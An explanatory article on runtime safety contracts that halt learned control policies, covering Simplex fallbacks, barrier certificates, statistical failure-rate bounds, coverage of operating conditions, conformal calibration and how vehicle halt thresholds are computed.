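# Runtime safety contracts that halt a policy when its verified safety margin falls too low

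## What is a runtime safety contract, and what does halting a policy mean?

A runtime safety contract states in writing the measurable conditions under which a learned policy may run and what happens when one of them fails. A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns a system's observations into its next action. A warehouse robot's policy, for example, might turn camera images into wheel speeds. Engineers write these contracts because they can seldom prove in advance that a large network will always act safely, and good test results may not carry over to the places where the machine later works. While the conditions hold, the policy stays in control. When one fails, a simpler system takes over, and in the strictest version the policy stays disconnected until someone deliberately restores it.

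### States, certificates and monitors

Consider a car driving straight at a wall, an example from the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021). Two numbers describe its state: the distance d to the wall and the speed v towards it. The safe set contains every state that violates no safety requirement, which here means every state in which the car has not hit the wall. A car half a metre from the wall at highway speed is still in the safe set, although nothing can save it. Designers therefore work with a smaller set, the recoverable set: the states from which the fallback can still keep the system inside the safe set. The fallback is the simpler controller, stopping procedure or person that takes over from the policy. For the car it is full braking. (Usage varies. Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the constraint set and keep the name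 "safe set" for the smaller one.)

Suppose the brakes can slow the car by 1 metre per second every second. At speed v, the car needs v²/2 metres to stop, so at distance d from the wall its state is recoverable exactly when h = 2d − v² is zero or more. When the car is 8 metres from the wall, the highest recoverable speed is 4 metres per second. At 5 metres per second it would need 12.5 metres to stop, so a collision is certain even though the car has not yet touched anything.

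The function h is a simple certificate, meaning a function or proof that shows the system stays in the safe set if certain conditions hold. Under full braking, d falls at the rate v and v falls at the rate 1, so h changes at the rate −2v + 2v, which is zero. A car that starts braking with h at zero or above therefore keeps it there and stops without passing the wall.

The guarantee applies only if its conditions hold. On ice, the brakes no longer deliver what the proof assumes, but h has the same value as before. The problem is worse when the certificate is itself a trained network. A learned certificate may lose its validity in deployment, when the system moves differently from the way it moved in training. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* by checking the certificate against trajectories observed during operation.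 A runtime monitor is the component that does this kind of checking. It raises an alarm to signal that a condition has failed, and the alarm is false if the policy was in fact safe.

### The assume/guarantee form

The term "contract" comes from programming, where Bertrand Meyer introduced it with the language Eiffel. A programmer specifies the conditions that must hold before a piece of software runs, the conditions that will hold afterwards, and invariants that hold throughout. A program can check these conditions as it runs (*Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, 2019). Control engineers later adopted the general form, in which a component guarantees stated behaviour if its environment meets stated assumptions.

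*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a contract as a pair (D, Ω), where D is the set of input signals the contract allows for and Ω is the set of acceptable input-output pairs. A component satisfies the contract if, for every input u in D and every output y it can produce from u, the pair (u, y) lies in Ω. In one example, the assumption is that the input stays constant at some value between −1 and 1, and the guarantee is that after k steps the output is within 2⁻ᵏ of the input. A device that starts at zero and moves halfway to the input at each step satisfies this contract, because the gap after k steps is 2⁻ᵏ times the size of the input.

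If the same device receives a constant input of 3, the gap is three times the limit at every step. The device still satisfies the contract, because the contract requires nothing for inputs outside the stated range. Every assume/guarantee contract has this weakness. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu et al. (2026) study controllers that software generates from such specifications. They warn that a change in the environment's behaviour can silently break most of what the controller was supposed to guarantee.

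The obvious remedy is to verify the contract before deployment and monitor its assumptions afterwards. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) combines the two steps, but the monitor cannot directly check the contract's assumption, which concerns the world outside the component. It can instead check a related assumption inside the component's own code. The two assumptions do not match perfectly, so some violations go undetected.

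### Contracts that carried failure rates

In safety engineering, developers often write a safety case before a dangerous machine enters service. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. The evidence may include a failure rate from a handbook, and that rate can turn out to be wrong. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, propose contracts that record how much error in the rate is acceptable.

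Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that moves among people, and the hazard is that it loses its ability to detect obstacles while moving. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to produce a hazard, gives a failure probability of 7.36 × 10⁻⁸ against a permitted 10⁻⁷. The vehicle's control system contributes 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ of that. If everything else stayed the same, its contribution could rise to 2.99 × 10⁻⁸ before the total reached the limit. The threshold in the control system's contract is the corresponding rate of 3.41 × 10⁻¹² dangerous failures per hour, about eight and a half times the assumed rate. In service, a monitor continually divides the recorded failures by the monitored units' combined operating hours and marks the contract as broken once the result reaches the threshold.

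The threshold is so low that a single failure breaks the contract unless the units have already run for a combined total of about 290 billion hours. In effect, the monitor is an alarm for the first failure. Jaradat and Punnekkat also have it calculate confidence levels, which indicate how much longer engineers must collect data before the observed failure rate is informative.

When a contract of this kind is broken, engineers return to the affected branch of the fault tree and the affected claim in the safety case. The vehicle does not necessarily stop, because the authors assume that a redundant component can take over from the failing one.

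### Simplex: an unverified controller beside a verified one

The automatic response comes from the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two drives the machine. According to the paper, engineers first used Simplex to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers during operation, and later applied it to neural networks.

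The fallback continuously computes its own action, so one is ready whenever the monitor raises an alarm. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses as its baseline a version that gives the fallback control as soon as the safety margin drops to a preset threshold. This threshold is far enough inside the recoverable set that the fallback can still succeed. For the car, a designer might trigger full braking when h falls to 1 instead of waiting for it to reach 0.

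The design is attractive because engineers do not have to prove the high-performance controller safe. The guarantee depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and it holds whatever that controller does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification therefore becomes no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when the controller changes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, reach a similar design by asking how much confidence critical systems need. Conventional practice often requires less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing cannot establish that without a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible for trained networks. They prefer to surround the network with simpler guards. They concede, however, that many guards need machine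 learning themselves, if only to perceive other vehicles, and in those cases the trusted and untrusted parts are no longer cleanly separated.

The unverified controller can be a human pilot. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with this case because the same arrangement can guard a neural network.

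### Correcting an action, switching controllers, halting the policy

An alarm can lead to three quite different responses, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

The mildest intervention is to correct a single action and leave the policy in control. Engineers call the component that does this a filter or a shield. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes post-shields, which overwrite an unsafe action after the policy has selected it, from pre-shields, which remove unsafe actions beforehand. For continuous controls such as steering or thrust, a common filter calculates the safe action closest to the one the policy chose. Near the wall, it would reduce the throttle only as much as necessary. Designers choose a filter when they want the work, or the learning, to continue without interruption. A filter requires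 extra computation at every step and a model good enough to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. *Certify, Then Select* (2026), a recent robotics example, leaves a trained policy unchanged and certifies short sequences of the actions it generates. The safety proof covers every certified sequence the robot executes, whatever rule selects among them, as long as the errors in predicting the robot and the hazard stay within stated bounds.

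A temporary switch gives a fallback controller full control in place of the policy for a limited time. Hobbs and colleagues call a switch unlatched if control returns to the policy as soon as the alarm condition clears, and latched if the fallback keeps control until a separate release condition is met. An unlatched switch can chatter, which means that control flips back and forth while the state hovers around the threshold. Chattering wears out the actuators and jolts the passengers. Auto GCAS uses a latched switch, which holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course and then returns control to the pilot. A temporary switch suits passing dangers, particularly where one well-understood manoeuvre is easier to verify than a filter that must compute a new correction in every situation.

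Halting a policy means removing its authority to act until someone deliberately restores it. This is done with a latched switch that can only be released from outside the control loop, for example by a computer reset that a human operator supervises. If a gust pushes a drone towards a wall, the danger ends when the drone is back in a safe position. But if the policy fails more often than its developers believed, is working in untested conditions, or runs on a different network from the one they verified, returning to a calm state doesn't fix the problem, because the grounds for trusting the policy have gone. A low safety margin can have either kind of cause, so a contract that halts on a low margin treats the policy as suspect until someone has investigated.

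A machine may have to keep operating after its policy is halted, so a contract that halts a policy must also name the fallback. A train can stop, and Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a train that comes to a halt, after which its operators take it out of service, but an aircraft has to keep flying. *Assuring Degradation Cascades of Car Platoons via Contracts*, by Sljivo, Gallina and Kaiser, makes the same point about platoons, which are groups of cars that drive in close formation under automatic control. Simply switching the function off is not an option on a highway.

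### What makes a contract dynamic

A contract is dynamic if the monitor updates its measured values during use and, in some designs, its thresholds as well. In Jaradat and Punnekkat's vehicle, the monitor updates the observed failure rate but not the maximum. *Run time safety analysis for automotive systems* used the phrase "dynamic safety contracts" for cars that exchange uncertain information with their surroundings, and proposed a software safety manager to enforce the rules. Müller (2019) developed the idea for vehicle platoons in *Contract-Based Safety Certification for the Dynamic Adaptation Behavior of Networked Embedded Systems*. His contracts tie each guarantee to the demands that must currently hold. For example, a following car may drive closer to the car ahead while it receives adequate data from that car. The system evaluates these dependencies continuously, and when some fail,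 it uses the remaining guarantees to decide how far to degrade.

Müller fixes all the permitted variations at development time, which seems right, because a threshold that can change during operation can be loosened until the alarm stops. Georgescu et al. allow more freedom by adapting the specification itself after the environment has violated its assumptions, but they leave open how the people responsible should specify which guarantees to keep. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a system can change contracts without losing safety, but the proof requires that each change happen between episodes of operation and that one shield stay in force throughout each episode.

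### Four conditions

A contract for a learned policy can draw on four conditions, each of which answers a different question.

- Empirical safety is a statistical bound on how often the policy fails, computed from observed runs, and it answers the question of how often things go wrong.
- Coverage is the share of real operating conditions that the safety evidence represents, and it answers whether the evidence applies here; in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026), for example, situations with too few records in the logs get no useful bound at all.
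- Safety margin is how much disturbance, error or delay the system can absorb before a safety requirement may fail, and it answers how close the system is to trouble now.
- Policy alignment, which in this context has nothing to do with human values, is agreement between the running policy's behaviour and the policy or certificate that engineers verified, and it answers whether the proof still applies after a change such as the policy updates that *SafeAdapt* (2026) studies.

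Researchers have published work on each of the four, mostly in separate literatures. No published source appears to combine them into one contract, so the combined version uses parts designed for other purposes.

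## How much does a good test record prove, and about which conditions?

A policy that passed every test can still fail in use. There may have been too few tests to reveal a rare failure, or the test circumstances may have differed from those in which the machine later operates. A contract's empirical safety condition addresses the number of tests, and its coverage condition addresses the test circumstances.

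### The exact bound on a failure rate

Suppose a warehouse robot completes n test runs and fails in k of them. Assume that every run fails with the same unknown probability p and that no run influences another. The chance of seeing k or fewer failures is then

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) counts the ways to pick which i of the n runs fail. This chance shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the value of p at which it has shrunk to a small number δ, say 5%. Any higher failure rate would produce a record this good less than 5% of the time, so engineers can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. *COIN* (2025), a paper on when a language model should decline to answer, includes a proof that it holds with the stated confidence.

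If no run fails, the sum has only one term, and solving (1 − p)ⁿ = δ for p gives the bound 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence, this is approximately 3/n, so 299 clean runs support a failure rate below 1%, and 2,995 support a rate below 0.1%. A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound from 0.10% to about 0.16%, and the team would need about 4,740 runs in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 0.1%. Supporting a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion clean runs.

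Robot experiments are usually small. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a robot that succeeds in all 20 trials. The two-sided 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends down to 83.2%, so the robot might still fail about one time in six.

The more familiar formula, an average plus or minus a margin of error, is unreliable for good records. With no failures, its margin is zero, as if 20 clean runs proved that failure was impossible. The Wilson interval is a better approximation, but in small samples it can still contain the true rate less often than its stated confidence level. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson for that reason, even though the wider intervals make its shield block more actions.

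The exact bound still depends on the assumption that runs are independent. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), a study of software tests that fail intermittently, warns that clustered failures can leave longer failure-free stretches than the formula predicts. Suppose the robot's 3,000 runs consist of 30 runs on each of 100 days, and that it fails only when the light is bad all day. The team has then sampled only 100 days, and 100 days without a failure can't rule out bad light on about 3% of days.

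### Twelve policies against a 5% limit

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, used this bound to build an acceptance test for buyers who can only send a policy observations and watch its actions. They trained policies with four algorithms in each of three simulated environments, then ran 10,000 episodes for each combination of policy and noise setting. A policy passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%.

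An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget, so a policy can't score well by giving up early or by ignoring the budget. One policy for a four-legged robot failed at its task in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%.

When a policy is tested under many noise settings, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be much higher than the chance for any single bound. With nine bounds that each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the overall chance can be well above 10%. GS and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 10% by nine. Each bound then has to hold with about 98.9% confidence, and all nine hold together with at least 90% confidence.

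Without added noise, two of the twelve policies passed. One policy, for a simulated car, failed in 4.60% of episodes, which is under the limit, but it was rejected because its corrected bound was 5.10%. A single test at 90% confidence would have put the bound at about 4.9% and passed the policy. A test of safety alone would also have passed it, with a bound of 3.41%. Either choice is defensible, but the people who write a contract have to choose before they see the results.

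The safety budget matters even more. GS and colleagues trained the safety-constrained policies with a cost limit of 25 but judged them against a budget of 100. For the best four-legged robot policy under adversarial disturbances, the average bound on the failure rate was 3.2% with a budget of 100, 37.6% with a budget of 50, and 79.5% with the training limit of 25. A 5% failure threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which budget defines a failure.

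The correction covers noise settings but not a choice among policies. If 20 policies each fail exactly 1% of the time, each has about a 5% chance of completing 299 clean runs, and the chance that at least one does is about 64%. A developer who tests all 20 and submits the one with the best record needs to correct for that search too.

Policies whose failure rate is close to the allowed limit need more test episodes to certify. At 90% confidence, 45 episodes without a failure support a failure rate below 5%. A policy with ten failures needs 306 episodes to support the same claim, and one with a hundred needs 2,275. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible. This saves effort, but the ordinary bound is not valid if testers stop as soon as the results are favourable. Repeated checks require statistical methods designed for them, both in testing and when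 a monitor checks a policy during operation.

One of the two successful policies steers a simulated robot to a goal. It failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise, and adding noise to its actions hardly changed that rate. With Gaussian noise scaled to 5% of each sensor's range added to its observations, it failed in 38.9%. Both figures are precise because each comes from ten thousand episodes, but neither could have been predicted from the other.

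### The same system, scored at 94% and 86%

Every failure rate is an average over some mix of conditions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance over a fixed distribution of environments, which might differ in objects, lighting and starting positions. If the mix changes, the failure rate can change even though the policy hasn't.

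*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a German customer would see 90.7% accuracy. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results to match the real proportions, but neither could have estimated the classifier's accuracy on foxes, because neither tested any.

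The contract addresses this problem with a coverage condition, but "coverage" has other meanings in the same literature. Programmers use it for the share of a program's code that their tests execute. Statisticians use it for the probability that a calibrated bound contains the true value, which is better called calibration coverage. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses it for the share of cases in which a cautious model gives an answer. The contract's meaning is closest to one that *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes for automated driving, which is how much of the operational design domain a set of recorded scenarios covers. The operational design domain is the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to work.

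### Estimating coverage

The most direct method is to sort conditions into categories and compare each category's share of the tests with its share of real operation. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) does this with 32 combinations of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed. It halves the sum of the absolute differences to get the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no categories in common.

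If the policy fails equally often within each category in tests and in use, its overall failure rates in the two settings can differ by at most the distance between the two mixes of categories. With 2,995 clean runs and a distance of 0.05, the upper bound on the failure rate in use is therefore about 5.1%, roughly fifty times the 0.1% bound from the runs alone. The true rate may be much lower, but the test record doesn't prove that it is. The real mix is also uncertain because engineers estimate it from limited observations, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a range for the distance.

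Aviation guidance divides coverage into completeness, meaning that the data include all relevant combinations of conditions, and representativeness, meaning that the proportions are right. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency requires evidence of both but sets no numerical threshold for representativeness. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes thresholds based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), where P is a category's intended share and Q its share of the data. It rates a divergence below 0.05 as excellent, below 0.15 as good, and 0.5 or more as a failure.

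A single score like this can hide a serious gap. Suppose it rains during 1% of operation and the tests include no rain at all. Stefani and colleagues assign an empty category a share of one in a million to keep the divergence finite. With natural logarithms, the divergence is then about 0.08, which counts as good on their scale. Their procedure includes a separate completeness check to guard against this, so that check can't be optional.

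### What reweighting can and cannot repair

If the tests include every condition but in the wrong proportions, engineers can correct the failure rate by multiplying each result by an importance weight, as Wiesbrock's testers could have done. The weight is the condition's frequency in real operation divided by its frequency in the tests. For example, if rain makes up 10% of operation but only 1% of the tests (30 of 3,000 runs), each rainy run has a weight of 10.

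The correction removes the bias but cannot make up for missing evidence. Thirty clean runs in rain show only that the failure rate in rain is below about 9.5%. Rain alone could then add almost one percentage point to the overall failure rate, which 3,000 clean runs had seemed to limit to 0.1%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes the same problem with a general bound, whose error term grows in proportion to the largest weight.

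Reweighting also assumes that the same conditions still lead to the same outcomes. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) proves that exact weights recover the right average under that assumption, and lists four reasons why reweighting might fail in practice: outcomes have changed, some conditions are missing from the test data, the weights are wrong, or there is too little data. Outcomes can change, for example, when a robot's brakes wear. The robot may travel the same aisles under the same lights, so all its weights equal 1, but it stops too late. *Available Guardrails* reports an experiment with this kind of shift in a classification system. When 5% of outcomes had shifted, fresh labels restored most of the system's precision, but it could then answer only about half as many cases. At 10%, it could answer none after recalibration.

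The most serious gap in a test record is a condition that was never tested. Suppose a robot does 2% of its runs in fog and nobody has tested it in fog. It may fail in none of those runs or all of them, so fog could add up to 2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and another million runs in clear air would not lower that limit. An average failure rate is also the wrong measure for a runtime monitor. When fog comes down, the monitor must either halt the policy or let it continue, and a good average over the year doesn't show whether the policy is safe in fog.

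The obvious alternative is to test every condition separately, but that takes many runs. To support a failure rate below 1% in each of 32 categories, with 95% confidence in all 32 claims together, a team needs 643 runs without a failure in each category, or 20,576 in total. Dividing the conditions into finer categories multiplies the number of runs needed.

### Recognising an untested condition

A monitor can instead measure how far current conditions lie from those on record. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a bell-shaped curve around each recorded condition. Its height αᵢ is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the curves with the formula

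α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x)).

At two standard widths from a single record, α is about 0.14. A second record at the same distance raises it to about 0.25, because each nearby record adds support. A condition counts as inside the operational domain if α reaches a threshold. A high α shows only that someone collected data nearby, not that the policy performed well there.

Christensen and colleagues set the threshold by split conformal calibration, which several parts of a safety contract can use. Suppose engineers set aside 99 recordings that were not used to build the map and score each one for how unfamiliar it looks. If a new recording comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. The chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest of the original 99 is therefore at most 5%. In general, to limit this chance to α (now an error rate), engineers use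 the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of n scores as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The argument requires exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines to mean that reordering the data, including the new case, leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent samples from one source meet this requirement, but a set of summer recordings plus a new one made in winter generally doesn't. The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected, and *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) studies how results vary between them. With 99 recordings, the figure for a particular set has a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

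What a calibrated error rate proves depends on which error it limits. Christensen and colleagues' 5% limits how often the monitor wrongly excludes a familiar condition, but not how often it accepts an unfamiliar one. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) similarly calibrates a failure detector on successful runs, which limits how often a successful run sets off a false alarm but doesn't establish how many failures the detector misses.

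### DEPLOY-RL and its deployment contract

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, combine failure rates, a stated mix of conditions and conformal calibration in a written contract. It has four entries:

- a stress distribution, which specifies the noise, delays and drift the policy must handle and mixes 70% normal with 30% stressful scenarios
- a failure limit ε, set at 5%
- an error level α for the calibration, set at 10%
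- a fallback, which is a conventional industrial controller

The contract governs whether to deploy a trained policy. It lacks the safety margin and the check on the running policy that a complete runtime contract would need.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a proprietary simulation of a paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark that simulates a chemical plant. Each run starts with a score of 1, loses points for safety violations, severe tail outcomes and slow recovery, and fails if it scores below 0.8. Since violations carry only half the weight, a run can contain some and still count as safe.

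For each policy, the method first looks for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. A statistical model predicts the score across the range of stresses, and the method next simulates the condition that best combines a predicted score close to 0.8, high uncertainty in that prediction, and high likelihood under the contract. This took 152 simulations on average, compared with 280 to 320 for two established alternatives. An earlier boundary search needed 185, so the method used only 18% fewer simulations than that search.

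A search like this is good at finding failures but can't show how often they occur, because it deliberately favors scenarios where failure is likely. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the general point that a counterexample proves a failure is possible but does not establish whether the failure rate is acceptable. Jang and colleagues therefore use the search results only as inputs to a neural network that predicts the policy's risk, p̂. They label each calibration policy safe or unsafe by testing it on fresh scenarios from the contract's own distribution, and recommend using at least 500. Even with 500 scenarios, a policy with a true failure rate of 6% has about a one-in-five chance of being labeled safe.

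The calibration set contains 500 policies. Safe policies score 0, and unsafe ones score 1 − p̂, which is high when the network's risk estimate p̂ was too low. The safety allowance q is the 451st smallest score. The rule deploys a new policy if p̂ + q is at most 5%, rejects it if p̂ exceeds 5%, and otherwise abstains and leaves the fallback in control.

In Jang and colleagues' experiments, 4.4% of the policies that the method deployed were unsafe, against 8.6% for the best competing method in the main comparison. The method's coverage, the share of policies on which it reached a definite decision, was 88.6%. When they adjusted all methods to 85% coverage, the unsafe share was 4.8% for this method and 7.2% for the earlier boundary search. Removing abstention had the largest effect, raising the share of unsafe deployments to 16.4%.

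The theorem behind the method limits the joint probability that a policy is unsafe and that the rule deploys it to 10%. The experiments instead measure the share of deployed policies that are unsafe, which can be much higher. Suppose the rule examines 100 policies and deploys 20, of which 10 are unsafe. The joint rate is 10%, as the theorem allows, but half the deployed policies are unsafe. A rule can also meet the limit simply because few policies are unsafe. If at most 49 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe, q is normally zero, and even a rule that deployed every policy would stay near 10%. The measured 4.4% is therefore encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

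The guarantee also requires the new policy to be exchangeable with the calibration policies, which Jang and colleagues generated by varying training settings and random seeds. They list selection bias as one thing that breaks this assumption. A company would introduce that bias by training fifty policies and submitting its favourite.

The contract's stress distribution matters most. When deployment conditions differed from it by 10%, the share of unsafe deployments rose from 4.4% to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Repeated recalibration on recent data reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%, about twice the original 4.4%. All of these results come from simulation, including the shifts in conditions. Jang and colleagues accept that their guarantees are relative to the simulator, and recommend running a policy in shadow mode, where it computes actions without controlling the plant, before giving it control.

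## What is a verified safety margin, and how is it computed while a policy runs?

A safety margin measures how much more the system can absorb before a requirement may fail. It is verified if someone has proved that a positive value implies safety, given stated assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. The monitor computes the margin at every step and halts the policy if the margin falls below a threshold. The contract uses a margin instead of a failure rate because the monitor has to judge the machine's current state, and a failure rate summarises thousands of runs.

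Engineers use the word "margin" for several quantities with different units, so a contract has to name the one it uses.

### Distance, barrier value, perturbation size and expected loss

Distance to the nearest obstacle is the easiest margin to measure, but it ignores speed. The brakes of the car in the earlier example slow it by 1 metre per second every second. When the car is 8 metres from the wall, it may have plenty of room to stop or none to spare, depending on its speed.

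A reachability function takes speed into account. Its value at a state x is

V(x) = max over control signals of (min over future times t of l(x(t))),

where l is the distance to a violation at a given moment. V is therefore the closest the system will come to a violation if the best possible controller takes over now. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial, compare ways of computing it. At 8 metres and 2 metres per second, the car needs 2 metres to stop, so V is 6 metres. At 4 metres per second, V is zero.

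Barrier functions are less tightly defined, and many can serve the same system. The car's certificate h = 2d − v² is one of them. At 8 metres and 2 metres per second, its value is 12, in metres squared per second squared. Multiplying h by 100 gives an equally valid certificate with a value of 1,200 in the same state. A threshold such as "halt below 1" therefore means little until engineers work out what a drop of 1 represents in metres or seconds.

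A certified perturbation size describes how much input error a policy tolerates. In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) look for the largest ε such that no sequence of changes to the observations, each of size at most ε, can lead the policy into an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. For a camera, ε might be a change in pixel brightness. Their method covers policies that first estimate the state and then choose from a fixed list of actions. For a given ε, it bounds the state estimates that altered observations could produce, finds every action those estimates could trigger, and uses a simulator to check where the actions lead. Finding the largest ε exactly is usually infeasible, so the method gives a lower bound on it.

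Some certificates use the same kind of perturbation budget to protect a policy's reward instead of its safety. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) certifies a policy's expected return, or expected total reward, against changes to the observations whose combined size over an episode stays within a budget. The combined size is the square root of the sum of squares, so a budget of 1 allows a change of 0.1 at each of 100 steps, or a single change of 1. The method adds random noise to the observations and records how often the policy reaches a given return. If the policy reaches that return with a probability of at least 95% without an attack, and the budget equals the noise's standard deviation, the probability under attack is still at least 74%.

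Expected loss from a wrong action is also measured in reward. It is the return expected after the best action minus the return expected after the action chosen. If a crash deducts 100 points, an action that adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash has an expected loss of 0.1, the same as an action that is certain to lose 0.1 points by wasting time. Wu and colleagues object to this mixing of safety with efficiency, and their objection seems decisive for a halting contract.

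None of these four quantities converts into another at a fixed rate. A fast robot 5 metres from a shelf might crash after a tiny change to its camera image, while a parked robot 5 centimetres away might tolerate a large change. Converting between them would require a model of the machine, its sensors and its policy.

### Barrier conditions in discrete time

A monitor works in steps, so it needs a condition that links each step to the next. Let f(x, u) be the state one step after x if the system takes action u. A function h is a discrete-time barrier function if it meets two conditions:

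- h(x) is negative at every unsafe state
- from every state where h(x) ≥ 0, some action u within the actuators' limits gives h(f(x, u)) ≥ β(h(x))

Here β is a strictly increasing function with β(0) = 0. If h starts at zero or above and the system always takes such an action, h never becomes negative, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

A simple choice is β(r) = 0.9r, which allows h to fall by at most a tenth per step. Suppose h = 1 and the car is moving at 2 metres per second, with steps of 0.1 seconds. Full braking leaves h unchanged. If the policy keeps the car's speed constant instead, the car moves 0.2 metres closer and h falls to 0.6, which breaks the condition even though the car can still stop. A different β would permit a faster approach and still guarantee safety, so the choice of β determines how early the monitor flags a violation.

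The second condition requires only that a suitable action exists. A fallback could therefore keep the system safe, but the policy may not choose that action. To certify the policy itself, engineers must prove the inequality for the actions the policy takes.

The reachability function satisfies an equation of its own:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

A state's value, V, is the smaller of its current distance to a violation and the highest value the system can reach one step later. The states where V is zero or more form the largest recoverable set. In a racetrack example, Wang and colleagues show that this set shrinks inwards from the edges of the track as the car's speed rises. They also warn that discrete-time conditions cover only the sampled moments. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, a car moving at 2 metres per second travels 0.2 metres between checks.

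### Simulating the fallback

Most machines have no certificate as simple as 2d − v². In *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy*, Freire and Nicotra (2025) start with a controller that can bring the machine to rest at a chosen target. They define a dynamic safety margin as the smallest distance to any limit, including actuator limits, along the path the machine would follow under that controller. At each step, a monitor can simulate the controller from the current state and record the closest approach to a limit. Because the simulation is finite, it must end in a set of states where the controller is already known to be safe.

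If the fallback is full braking, the car at 8 metres and moving at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop, so its margin is 6 metres. If the fallback brakes only half as hard, the car needs 4 metres to stop and the margin falls to 4 metres. The measure suits a halting contract because it reflects the fallback that will actually take over, not an ideal one.

In *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* (2024), Freire and Nicotra had already proved that such margins satisfy the barrier conditions when the target is treated as part of the state. The paper also describes a method that needs less computation and uses an energy-like function that never increases under the controller. Engineers find the highest energy level that fits inside all the limits, and the margin is that level minus the current energy. In their simulations, barrier functions based on predicted trajectories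 could perform better but needed more computation.

### A halt threshold for a vehicle

For a robot driving straight at a fixed obstacle, basic mechanics gives the threshold. Let v be its speed and t the delay between a sensor reading and the moment the brakes take hold. The robot covers v × t during the delay and another v²/(2b) while braking at a rate b. The sensor may also overstate the distance by some error e. The monitor must therefore halt the policy when the measured distance falls to

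D = v × t + v²/(2b) + e.

For a robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, braking of 2 metres per second squared and a sensing error of 0.2 metres, D is 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.8 metres. The safety margin is the measured distance minus D, so a measured distance of 2.5 metres gives a margin of 0.7 metres.

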